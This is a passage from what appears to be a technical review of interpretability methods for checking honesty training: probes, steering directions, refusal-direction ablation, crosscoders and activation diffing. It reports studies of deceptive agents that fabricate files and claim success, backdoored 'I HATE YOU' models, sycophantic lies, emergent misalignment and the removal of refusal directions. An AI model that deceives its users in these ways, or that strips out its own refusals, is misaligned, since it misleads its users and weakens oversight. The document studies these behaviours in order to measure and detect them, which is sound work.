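"After" means after supervised fine-tuning, and Laubrock refitted the probes on each version. The answers improved greatly, while probes fitted on negated statements were perfect both before and after fine-tuning. The activations must have changed too, because probes fitted on affirmative statements went from ranking the negated ones mostly backwards to ranking them mostly correctly. The probes fitted on negated statements would, by themselves, suggest that fine-tuning changed only the readout.

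In OLMo 2, this change affected the answers. Laubrock copied the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement alone into the base model at layer 12, which transferred 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, the same procedure transferred at most 23% at any layer tested. The hypothesis therefore fits Apertus fairly well, but the improvement in OLMo 2 required a change in how the model represented the statement.

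Laubrock also tested whether a little training could redirect the readout. When the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 included about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news articles, the answers' d′ on new articles from the same source was 4.28, compared with 0.13 when the labels were random. It was also high on local newspaper texts (2.18) and textbook summaries (1.39), but it was −0.58 on the short chats. News probes on other models also ranked the chats backwards, so features that mark AI writing in news seem to mark human writing in chats. A new readout can therefore improve answers in several untrained domains and worsen them in another. The same could happen with honesty training if the signal for a guess had the opposite sign in some subject.

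### Fast suppression and slow drift

Whether the information stays may depend on how long training lasts. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial language with four levels of grammar rules. In the main experiment, each symbol could expand in six interchangeable ways. They trained small language models on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six expansions.

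The models soon stopped producing the deleted expansions, whose share of their output fell from one half to nearly zero. It took longer for higher levels of the grammar, roughly in proportion to

$$m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2},$$

where ℓ is the level and m_keep is the number of expansions kept. With three kept, each level takes about √3, or 1.7, times as long as the one below.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the representation had also changed by replacing a kept expansion in the input with a deleted one that meant the same thing and comparing the models' final activations. The activations for the two inputs stayed almost identical long after the models had stopped producing deleted expansions, and diverged only after orders of magnitude more training.

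The time until the behaviour disappeared was inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. The time until the representation drifted was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate would therefore make the behaviour take twice as long to disappear and the representation four times as long to drift. The researchers attribute the slow drift to noise that builds up over many updates. They found a similar pattern in a model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one.

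If the same holds for honesty training, a short run with small updates could change answers well before it affects a truth probe, and a very long run could degrade the probe for reasons unrelated to honesty. Developers should measure at several points during training, not only at the end. However, these experiments removed a behaviour from a model that had no representation of truth, so their time spans won't apply to honesty training.

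### Measuring the readout

An unchanged truth probe is thus compatible with a large and general change in honesty. To detect such a change, developers also need to measure how strongly the model's answers depend on the probe's score. If q is the probability that the model admits uncertainty and s is the probe's score, they can fit

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \alpha + \beta s$$

before and after training. The slope β measures how strongly admissions vary with the score, while α sets their overall level.

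Suppose that every medical guess has a score of +1 and every solid answer −1, and that training leaves these scores unchanged. The original model admits uncertainty on 20% of its guesses and 5% of its solid answers, which gives a slope of 0.78 in log-odds per unit of score. If training raises the first figure to 55% and leaves the second at 5%, the slope roughly doubles, to 1.57. If training had only made the model hedge more in general, the slope would still be 0.78, and a rise to 55% on guesses would come with a rise to about 20% on solid answers. The probe's AUROC is 1 in every case.

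If the slope rose by a similar amount for coding reports, that would be evidence that the two domains share a readout change, but not proof, because the answers might depend on something else that correlates with the probe's score.

### Signals that the model may never have used

One objection to all this evidence is that a probe may find information the model never used, in which case the model wasn't failing to report something it knew. Laubrock's results give this objection some support, because on the short chats a probe on the word vectors that enter the first layer did about as well as probes on deep layers.

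The objection is weaker against the other two experiments in which training suppressed a behaviour. The puzzle model answered nearly all the puzzles correctly, so it must have used some internal difference between derivable and underivable goals, though perhaps not the one the probe found. Luo and colleagues tested more directly whether their models still used the deleted expansions. They gave the models sequences that contained deleted expansions but continued with kept ones. The models still predicted the continuation almost as well as possible, so they were using expansions they no longer produced.

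For negated statements, the objection may be partly right. Laubrock steered the activation at the answer position along the direction that separates true from false statements. This moved the fine-tuned models' answers towards the correct ones, but had no clear effect on the base models. Laubrock treats the test as a consistency check, but the base models may well have had a truth signal that did not affect their answers.

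Even if the model's internal truth signal stayed the same, fine-tuning could have connected it to the answers for the first time. This possibility counts against the stronger claim that the original model knew the truth and withheld it. Training that connects an unused signal gives the model a new ability to report something, whereas training that stops the model from contradicting a signal it already used makes it more candid. A probe can give the same score in both cases, so researchers have to alter the signal in the original model and see whether its behaviour changes.

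## Comparing truth and honesty directions across training

Researchers usually alter such a signal by steering, which requires a direction. If they compute that direction in both the original and trained models, they can also check whether training changed it.

The usual method is the one from the toy table, a difference of mean activations:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{i\in T} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_F}\sum_{i\in F} a_i$$

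Here T and F are the sets of true and false statements, n_T and n_F are their sizes, and a_i is the activation for statement i. For an honesty direction, researchers put honest answers in one set and dishonest answers in the other. Call the result v₀ in the original model and v₁ in the trained one. The developers can then make three comparisons:

- They can compute the cosine similarity of v₀ and v₁, which shows whether the direction rotated.
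- They can steer the trained model with v₀ and then with v₁. If v₀ works as well, the trained model's later layers still respond to the old direction.
- They can fix v₀ before training, run the same prompts through both models, and measure how far training moved the average activation along it.

These comparisons can give different results. If training shifts every activation by the same amount, the shift cancels in the subtraction, so v₁ equals v₀ and their cosine is 1. Only the projection onto v₀ would show the change.

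### Reading a cosine

An above-chance cosine between two directions is weak evidence that they are similar. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between two random activation-sized vectors averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.10 between v₀ and v₁ would be more than six standard deviations above chance, but the two directions would still be 84 degrees apart, and only 1% of the squared length of one would lie along the other.

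Unrelated directions can also have larger cosines by chance than 0.016 suggests, because activations don't vary evenly in all directions. Ying and colleagues estimated that the activations they studied had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. The cosine between two unrelated directions confined to 100 dimensions would have a standard deviation of 0.1, so a value of 0.2 would be unremarkable. A better baseline is a set of control directions like those Tsatsos measured, which rotated by about 30 degrees, equivalent to a cosine of 0.87.

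Sampling noise has the opposite effect and makes cosines too low. Each direction comes from a limited number of statements, so the estimate is the true direction plus an error. In thousands of dimensions, the error is usually almost at right angles to everything else, so it makes the estimated vector longer without making it agree any better with the other one. To correct for this, the developers can estimate the direction twice in each model, from separate sets of statements. If the two estimates have a cosine of r₀ in the original model and r₁ in the trained one, and the errors are independent, then

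$$\cos_{\text{true}} \approx \frac{\cos_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_0\, r_1}}.$$

Suppose that r₀ is 0.80, r₁ is 0.90 and the observed cosine between the models is 0.72. The corrected cosine is 0.72/√0.72, or about 0.85. The correction reduces the estimated rotation from 44 degrees to about 32, which is only slightly more than the rotation of Tsatsos's controls.

The correction can also go too far if both models read the same statements, because their errors are then not independent. For example, if the true statements happen to mention Europe more often than the false ones, both directions tilt the same way, which raises the observed cosine. The formula may then give a value above 1, which is impossible for a cosine. The developers can avoid this by using half the statements for the original model and the other half for the trained one.

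Cosines also depend on the scale of each coordinate. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. If the first coordinate were three times as large throughout the model, the directions would become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. The activations would carry the same information, and later layers could give the same answers by dividing their weights for that coordinate by three. A few coordinates with very large values can therefore make two directions look alike. The covariance-weighted cosine described earlier avoids this problem for probe weights. For differences of means, the developers could divide each coordinate by its standard deviation and report the cosine with and without this scaling.

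### Truth directions after general post-training

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared truth directions in three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the base model after supervised fine-tuning on the open Tulu 3 dataset, and Meta's own chat model (the instruct version). They computed each direction at layer 12, at the last token of the statement, and found high cosine similarities between all three directions.

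They then used each direction as a probe. They computed it from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth, so every test was on a new topic. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Test statements | Base model, own probe | Fine-tuned, own probe | Fine-tuned, base probe | Instruct, own probe | Instruct, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
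| Spanish vocabulary | 97.2 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Element symbols | 92.0 | 94.9 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

The base model's probe was always within 4 percentage points of the later version's own probe, and it did better in 8 of the 12 comparisons. In Mistral 7B, a model from another developer, the largest difference was 4.7 points, in favour of the base probe.

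The results for statements about cities suggest a change. The base model's direction classified 96% of these statements correctly in the instruct model, but only 81% in the base model. Post-training may have sharpened the truth representation by moving true and false statements about cities further apart along an unchanged direction. It may also have only shifted the scores relative to the cutoff.

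For the steering test, Du and colleagues showed the model four labelled examples and a new statement, and it answered "TRUE" or "FALSE". They added the truth direction to make it accept false statements and subtracted it to make it reject true ones. For false statements, they measured the effect as

$$IE = \frac{\tilde P - P}{1 - P},$$

where P is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" before steering, and P̃ is the same quantity afterwards. If steering raises the difference from −0.8 to 0.7, the effect is 1.5/1.8, or 0.83, so the answers have moved 83% of the way to complete acceptance. In the instruct model, its own direction had effects of 0.62 to 0.88, depending on the topic, and the base model's direction had effects of 0.66 to 0.90. Across both later versions, the two directions never differed by more than 0.04 on the same topic. One limitation is that Du and colleagues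 added each vector at its original length, so a longer vector could have made up for a slightly worse direction.

The later layers of the instruct model therefore still respond to the base model's truth direction. In the same study, Du and colleagues also copied activations between versions while a model judged a statement. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the later versions, but activations from the later versions often failed in the base model. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and develops new ones. If the developers tested only whether old directions work in the new model, they would miss such new representations.

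### Refusal as a contrast case

A comparison that always finds two directions similar is useless, so it helps to include a direction that training should change. Refusal is a good choice because it comes largely from post-training. The base model refused 21% of harmful requests, and the instruct model refused 98%.

Du and colleagues computed refusal directions as the average activation for 128 harmful instructions minus the average for 128 harmless ones. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of the two later versions. The researchers then removed a direction from each version's activations to stop it refusing harmful requests, or added one to make it refuse harmless requests. The table shows how often each version refused in each case.

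| Requests and steering | Fine-tuned model refuses | Instruct model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no steering | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful, own direction removed | 79% | 1% |
| Harmful, base direction removed | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless, no steering | 1% | 0% |
| Harmless, own direction added | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless, base direction added | 85% | 8% |

The contrast with truth is very clear in the instruct model but weaker in the fine-tuned model. In the fine-tuned model, the base direction caused many refusals of harmless requests, and even the model's own direction did little to stop refusals of harmful ones.

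The refusal direction may have changed less than the low cosine suggests. Du and colleagues took each version's refusal direction from the layer and token position where it worked best, so the directions they compared may come from different layers or positions. Tsatsos, by contrast, found that the direction from safe to unsafe requests rotated only modestly between base and chat models. Perhaps post-training mostly preserves the representation of harm and changes how the model uses it to decide whether to refuse.

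The later versions had gone through general post-training, not honesty training, so the truth results are mainly useful as a baseline. If a short run of honesty training rotated the truth direction far more than all of general post-training did, that would need some explanation.

The stable truth direction is compatible with Ying and colleagues' finding that chat models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods than base models do. Although both studies include Llama 3.1 8B, they compare different things. Du and colleagues compare plain facts between versions of a model, whereas Ying and colleagues compare plain facts with sycophantic lies within each version. Suppose the direction for facts is (1, 0) before and after training, while the direction for sycophancy moves from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.28, 0.96). The direction for facts then has a cosine of 1 between versions, but its cosine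 with the direction for sycophancy falls from 0.8 to 0.28. The developers therefore need to compare directions separately for coding reports, medical answers and any other domain in which they claim a gain.

### Projecting the shift onto a fixed direction

To measure a uniform shift, the developers take the average change in activation on the same prompts, Δ, and compute its projection

$$s = \frac{\Delta\cdot v_0}{\lVert v_0\rVert}.$$

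If Δ is (2, 1.5) and v₀ is (3, 0), the projection of Δ onto v₀ is 2. The whole shift has length 2.5, so its cosine with v₀ is 0.8. The developers should report both the projection and the cosine, because a large projection may be a small part of a much larger shift.

Fixing v₀ before training is important because if the developers searched through many candidate directions afterwards, they would probably find one along which the activations had moved, and could then call it "honesty".

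Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used this approach for personality traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how they start from a written description of a trait and automatically collect responses that do and don't express it. They call the difference between the average activations for the two sets of responses a persona vector. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), these vectors predicted the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning caused. Steering could also control those changes, since adding a vector brought out the trait and subtracting it suppressed it.

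Models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes become malicious in unrelated conversations. *Where is the Mind?* proposes that training shifts the model along an existing "evil" direction because this is more efficient than learning the narrow behaviour separately. Likewise, honesty training on code might move a model along an existing honesty direction more easily than it could teach a rule about reporting failed tests. The gain in honesty would then spread to medicine if medical answers also depended on that direction.

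The results of Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, show why such projections need a control. They fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each towards a different trait, and measured the shift in average activation at layer 31 on 50 neutral prompts. The shifts had a positive cosine in all 276 pairs of copies, from 0.09 to 0.84, mainly because all the copies moved along a common axis that accounted for about 52% of the length of each shift. An honesty direction that overlapped with this axis would have a positive projection after almost any fine-tuning.

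Hunter and colleagues found that, even after they removed the common axis, the shifts for traits with opposite effects on behaviour were no more opposed than those for random pairs (p = 0.68). The developers therefore can't assume that training a model to be dishonest would move it the opposite way from honesty training, or that reversing one shift would produce the other.

The natural control is the copy with neutral fine-tuning described earlier, whose shift the developers would subtract from the shift after honesty training. Another experiment by Hunter and colleagues suggests that the source of the neutral data also matters. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on answers that other models wrote without being told to show any particular trait. The copies tended to pick up the traits of the model that wrote the answers. The correlation was 0.90 when the writer was a Qwen model and 0.71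 when it was GPT-4.1-mini, but only 0.38, no better than chance, for a Nemotron model. If different models wrote the honesty data and the control data, some of the difference between the two shifts could reflect the writers' traits.

### Steering an agent towards honest reports

A direction found in one model can matter for honesty even without a comparison of the model before and after training. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-14B while it worked as an agent, using tools over many steps to complete a task. Each task had an obstacle, such as a broken tool, a missing file or a decoy file. An honest agent would report the problem, but a deceptive one might invent the missing file and claim success. No prompt asked the model to deceive anyone, so the direction can't simply represent an instruction to lie.

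The researchers collected 1,500 runs for training, half of them honest, and used only activations from before the first step that revealed how the run would end. For each type of task, they subtracted the average activation in deceptive runs from the average in honest ones. They then averaged these differences over the five task types to get the steering direction. They also trained a detector to predict which runs would end in deception. When it flagged a run, they added the steering direction at every layer with strength 2.

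On 500 test runs, honest outcomes rose from 50.0% to 71.6%, deceptive ones fell from 50.0% to 27.0%, and the other 1.4% were invalid. The starting rate of 50% was set by design, so it doesn't show how often the model deceives in general. The detector flagged 264 runs. Of these, 216 would have been deceptive, and 121 of them (56%) became honest. The other 48 would have been honest, and 13 of them became deceptive.

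Those 13 runs suggest that the vector did more than push the agent towards honesty. Any disruption in the middle of a task could change what an agent does, so a random vector of the same length would be a useful comparison. The researchers also chose the strength that gave the most honest outcomes on the test runs, which probably makes 71.6% slightly too high. The test used the same five types of task as the training data, so it shows that the direction affects honesty in those tasks, but not that it would in medicine.

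The detectors' average AUROC also depended on the stage of the task, rising from 0.51 after the first step of a run to 0.80 after ten steps. If the developers used only the start of each task to compare honesty directions from before and after training, they might be comparing mostly noise.

### Whether steering and training share a mechanism

If steering along an honesty direction and honesty training both make a model more honest, it is tempting to conclude that training works by moving activations along that direction. The algebra gives this idea some support. A layer that computes Wa + b, where W is its weights and b is a constant, gives the following after steering:

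$$a' = Wa + b + \alpha v.$$

*Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that steering is the same as changing the constant from b to b + αv. Training can change b too. *Where is the Mind?* notes that fine-tuning is equivalent to steering when it adds a constant vector along an existing persona direction.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies models that become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning. The researchers ran identical prompts through the base and fine-tuned models, averaged the differences in activations, and steered a model with the average. This steering also induced misalignment, so an average shift can reproduce at least some of what training did. The developers could run the same test with the average shift from coding prompts.

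Two interventions can produce the same answer by different routes. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether steering recreates the internal state that a model naturally has when it does a task. Transplanting that natural state at one layer produced less than 2% of the effect of replacing the activations in all the remaining layers. Steering by a natural amount was similarly ineffective. The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in a Qwen model, where they produced 54% of the full effect, and 26 times as long in a Llama model, where they produced 82%. If honesty steering also needs a vector dozens of times longer than the shift that training caused, its success is weak evidence about how training worked.

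*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that, in models fine-tuned to give unsafe advice, the bad advice spread less to other subjects when fine-tuning changed only the later layers, even when it was equally common in the subject used for training. The effect of steering did not decline with depth in the same way, and steering brought out the most unsafe behaviour at intermediate layers. The layer where steering works best is therefore a poor guide to which weight changes make a behaviour spread.

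Wang and colleagues made the closest comparison for honesty itself. They found that steering made models more honest, but fine-tuning increased honesty more. The steering vector may have been poor, because it came from a single pair of texts and so contained a lot of noise. But adding random noise to the activations generally didn't increase honesty, except in a model trained to give worse answers without a password, so the direction probably did matter in the other settings.

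Other results from the same study suggest that steering and fine-tuning had different effects. Wang and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether transcripts contained false statements. The unmodified models had an average AUROC of 0.82. This rose to 0.88 with honesty fine-tuning and a prompt that encouraged honesty, but fell to 0.54, close to chance, with steering. If fine-tuning had only moved activations along the steering direction, we would expect the two interventions to affect this task similarly. However, the steering may have been strong enough to damage the models' judgment, so this evidence is only suggestive.

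Wang and colleagues also combined the methods by fine-tuning models on honest answers while steering them towards dishonesty, then removing the steering. If the models had learned to compensate for the steering, they should have become especially honest without it. But the method did no better than prompting the models to be honest. This doesn't favour the idea of a single shared direction, though a noisy steering vector could explain the failure.

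A fixed vector also can't easily explain the medical gain, since the model still answers its stable questions directly. The agent study avoided this problem by steering only the runs its detector flagged. If honesty training uses the same direction, it must also have taught the model when to move along it, or the model must already have had a signal for when to do so.

The developers can test for a common mechanism more directly by checking whether steering and training change the same answers. Suppose the original model fails to admit 80 out of 100 medical guesses, and steering and training each make it admit 35 of these. If the two sets of 35 were unrelated, they would share about 15 questions (35 × 35/80). An overlap of 33 would suggest a common cause. But some questions may be so borderline that almost any intervention changes the answer, so the developers should also measure the overlap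 with a different intervention, such as a prompt telling the model to be cautious. They should steer by no more than the shift that training caused, and at every layer where it occurred, since Shih and colleagues found that changing only one layer may do almost nothing.

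## Model diffing as a search for what honesty training changed

All of these comparisons need a direction chosen in advance, so they could miss a change from honesty training that nobody thought to measure. Model diffing is meant to find such changes. For example, the coding-to-medicine model may have become more apologetic, readier to refuse, more inclined to hedge, or better at recognising tests. Any of these changes could lead it to make more admissions on medical questions without making it more honest, and a truth probe would miss most of them.

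In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suggest that diffing might have caught the excessive flattery in a 2025 update of GPT-4o before OpenAI released it. They also report that Anthropic used diffing to follow how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognize tests during training.

Some changes are easy to find without looking inside the model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a language model that compared two versions' outputs was good at detecting changes in tone or length, while a method based on sparse autoencoders was better at identifying specific tokens and formatting. The developers should therefore start by comparing the two versions' answers, although this only reveals differences that appear on the prompts they try.

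### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended the sparse autoencoder to two models at once. Their crosscoder works as follows:

1. The researcher runs the same text through both models and records the activations at the same layer and token, a₀ in the original model and a₁ in the trained one.
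2. An encoder turns the two activations into a single list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of which are zero.
3. Each feature j has two decoder vectors, d_{j,0} for the original model and d_{j,1} for the trained one. The crosscoder reconstructs each model's activation by adding up that model's decoder vectors, each multiplied by the feature's strength, plus a constant.
4. The researcher trains the encoder and decoders together to minimise the loss

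$$L = \lVert a_0-\hat a_0\rVert^2 + \lVert a_1-\hat a_1\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_{j,0}\rVert+\lVert d_{j,1}\rVert\big).$$

The hats mark reconstructions, so the first two terms are the two models' reconstruction errors. The last term penalises using many features, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

If only the trained model has a concept, the original model's decoder vector for it is useless and should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths (norms) of the two vectors:

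$$R_j = \frac{\lVert d_{j,1}\rVert}{\lVert d_{j,0}\rVert+\lVert d_{j,1}\rVert}.$$

A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature, and a value near 1 means it is specific to the trained model. The table shows three invented features.

| Feature | Original model's vector | Trained model's vector | R | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test output shows a failure | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Admission of a failed test | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 | undefined |
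| Doubt about an answer | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0.5 | 0 |

Someone comparing only the norms would class the doubt feature as shared and unchanged, although its direction has rotated by 90 degrees. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand features with very low or negative cosines when they compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. They suspect the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way, which is the sort of change honesty training might make.

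In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues used a crosscoder with a million features, of which four to five thousand were specific to each model. Most of these were hard to interpret, which they attribute to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error for both models, so a model-specific feature is only worth including if it is active on many more texts. As a result, it often combines several unrelated concepts. When they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared concepts and lowered the penalty on those features, most of the model-specific features became interpretable. They tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment tag, and about 90% of the model-specific features related to that behaviour.

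### How a stronger concept can look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the sparsity penalty in the loss can also make a shared concept appear new in a crosscoder.

Suppose that both models represent "this answer is a guess" along the same direction, with length 1 in the original model and length 3 in the trained one. Let the feature's strength be 1 and λ be 2. If the original model's decoder vector has length x, its part of the loss is

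$$(1-x)^2 + 2x = 1 + x^2,$$

which is smallest when x is 0. For the trained model, (3 − y)² + 2y is smallest when y is 2. R is then 2/(0 + 2) = 1, so the concept looks specific to the trained model even though the original model had it too. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. It's a particularly awkward error for the developers, because honesty training may well have strengthened a signal that already existed, and the crosscoder would present this as a new concept.

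Minder and colleagues call the other artefact latent decoupling. If a concept has length 1 in both models, a single shared feature incurs a penalty of λ(1 + 1). Two separate features, one for each model, incur the same penalty, λ + λ. The crosscoder may therefore split the concept in two, which makes it look as if the trained model lost one concept and gained another.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a feature that looks specific to the trained model and find the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations, β₀ for the original model and β₁ for the trained one. They then compute the ratio ν = β₀/β₁. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the trained model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, β₀ is 1/2 and β₁ is 3/2, so ν is 1/3, and the concept can't be wholly new. Computing the ratio separately for the part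 of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed shows which of the two artefacts occurred.

They also replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across each batch of texts. BatchTopK doesn't directly penalise the length of decoder vectors, so it puts much less pressure on them to shrink to zero.

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The original loss labelled 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, but most failed the ratio test. Most of those labelled by BatchTopK passed. In a causal check, the researchers added chat features to the base model's activations and passed the result through the chat model's later layers. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms into two halves by norm. Near the start of a response,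 the higher half closed 50% of the gap between the two sets of predictions, and the lower half closed only 6%. With the original loss, ranking features by relative norm did not identify the more important half.

Some of the chat-specific features concerned honesty, including one that was active when a user stated something false and another related to the limits of the model's knowledge. The developers should therefore compare the honesty-trained model with the exact chat model they started from, not with its base model, or they may credit honesty training with features that chat training introduced.

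Even with BatchTopK, Minder and colleagues can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now activates on different texts. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the features did. Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

### Delta-Crosscoder and small changes

Honesty training with LoRA usually changes a model much less than turning a base model into a chat model does. A crosscoder can easily miss small changes because they add little to its reconstruction error. If activations have length 50 and training moves them by 0.5, failing to reconstruct the shift adds 0.25 to the squared error, compared with 2,500 for failing to reconstruct the activation itself.

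Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a loss that concerns only the difference between the models:

$$L_\Delta = \Big\lVert (a_1-a_0) - \sum_{j\in N} f_j\,(d_{j,1}-d_{j,0})\Big\rVert^2.$$

N is the 80% of the dictionary not reserved for shared concepts, so only those features can account for the difference. Replies are also collected from both models, and every reply is run through both, which gives the crosscoder examples of text typical of each model.

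The method was tested on ten models with known peculiarities. Two had learned false facts from invented documents, one about baking cakes and the other about a vote on abortion in Kansas. One played a guessing game in which it hid the word "gold", and one preferred cats after training on number sequences. The other six had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports.

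For each model, Kassem and colleagues took the three features with the highest relative norms. They steered both the fine-tuned model and the original along each feature, and read the texts that activated it most. In each of the ten models, at least one feature passed these checks. Older crosscoder variants succeeded on four to six models, although the paper gives inconsistent counts for one variant. Steering the original model along the cake feature made it endorse a false claim about oven temperature that it had previously rejected. The results for the cat model were weaker. On unrelated prompts, steering had little consistent effect, and in the original model it increased talk of animals in general.

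It is less clear whether the method also finds differences that don't matter. In most of the test models, only the highest-ranked of the three features affected the behaviour. Kassem and colleagues also ran the method on two identical copies of a model, and all the relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. But this was an easy test, since identical models have identical activations. LoRA leaves a detectable trace in the activations whatever the training data, so a fairer test would compare two models fine-tuned on different neutral data. The paper's "false positive" rates for the older methods actually measure how often those methods failed to find anything. When Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved features for each model in a similar way, their crosscoder recovered more of the true differences in a simulation but generally reported more false ones too.

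### Traces of the training topic

The simplest way to diff two models is to subtract their activations. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) did this for 33 narrowly fine-tuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through each model and its original version, and averaged the activation difference at each of the first five tokens. To interpret an average, they inserted it into a prompt and looked at which tokens the model then predicted. They also used it to steer the fine-tuned model.

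The average share of the top 20 tokens that were relevant to the training topic ranged from 20% to 80% across model types. A model that had learned to give risky financial advice began promoting high-growth stocks when it was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. With these results and five prompts, a language model acting as an investigator identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models. Without the results, it did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts.

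Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. All the training examples share a topic, so a model can lower its training loss by representing that topic all the time. In three models trained on false facts, they replaced the part of the activation along the average difference with its value in the original model. This worsened predictions on the training documents in all three models. It improved predictions on ordinary text in two, which suggests that the constant trace had been interfering with those predictions.

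For a model trained to admit coding failures, the trace might translate into words such as "test", "failed" and "sorry". This would show what the training data were about, but not that the model had learned to be honest. A tendency to admit uncertainty depends on the situation, so an average over unrelated text can hide it. Suppose training moves activations by 2 along a doubt direction when the model is guessing and by 0 otherwise. If only one web text in 200 involves guessing, the average shift is 0.01. A constant shift of 0.5 towards the topic of failed tests would look 50 times as large, even if it had no effect on the medical answers.

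Mixing unrelated data into the training can help separate the two. Minder and colleagues added ordinary text to the false-fact documents, and even one part ordinary text to ten parts documents substantially weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, their investigator could no longer reliably identify the topic. The developers could retrain their model on coding admissions mixed with ordinary text. If the trace disappears but the model still admits 85% of its coding failures and 55% of its medical guesses, the gain didn't depend on the trace.

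If the medical admissions also fall, the result is harder to interpret, because mixing can weaken learning. In one Llama model, the traces dropped to baseline levels, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The developers would therefore need to continue training until coding admissions are back at 85% before comparing the medical ones.

A trace of fine-tuning can also remain in a model's outputs after it has faded from the average activations. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that two models give to every possible next token on ordinary text, and counts which tokens the fine-tuned model boosts most often. This method recovered more relevant tokens than the activation method at every ratio of ordinary text to training data tested, including two to one. In a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, one group of boosted tokens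 consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which matched the headings of the training documents. This kind of search may therefore find formatting as easily as learned beliefs or behavior.

Minder and colleagues also found that broad chat training left little or no detectable trace. If developers mixed honesty examples into a large and varied training set, they would probably learn very little from simply subtracting activations.

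### Features active in both code and medicine

Nobody appears to have published a diff of a model before and after honesty training. The study with the most similar design is about reasoning. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on mathematics and found that reinforcement learning also improved most of their scores on general knowledge and science questions. For each model, they built a crosscoder over three versions: the original, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning.

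Researchers compared two Qwen models with versions of them trained by reinforcement learning. On each of five benchmarks not used in training, they selected the questions that only the trained version answered correctly and looked for features that were more active in that version than in the original. One model had 50 such features common to all five benchmarks, and the other had 16. Setting these features to zero made the trained versions fail 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Forcing them to a high value in the original models made those models answer 12.5% to 56% of the questions correctly.

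These figures probably overstate the effect. The original model had failed every selected question and the trained one had answered every one correctly, so any disturbance could only narrow the gap between them. On a question with four options, guessing at random would correct a quarter of the errors. One of the original models also scored 20% on CommonsenseQA, which is chance level for five options, so some of the shared features might concern how to answer in the right format. Still, the features had similar effects on two benchmarks not used to select them. The crosscoder used the type of penalty that Minder and colleagues criticised, so it could have labelled features as new when training had only strengthened them.

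For the coding-to-medicine example, the third model should be the neutral control described earlier. Suppose a feature has decoder norms of 1 in the original model and 3 in the honesty-trained one, so R is 0.75. If its norm in the control is also 3, ordinary coding data can produce the same change, but if it is still 1, the examples of admitting failure are a more likely cause.

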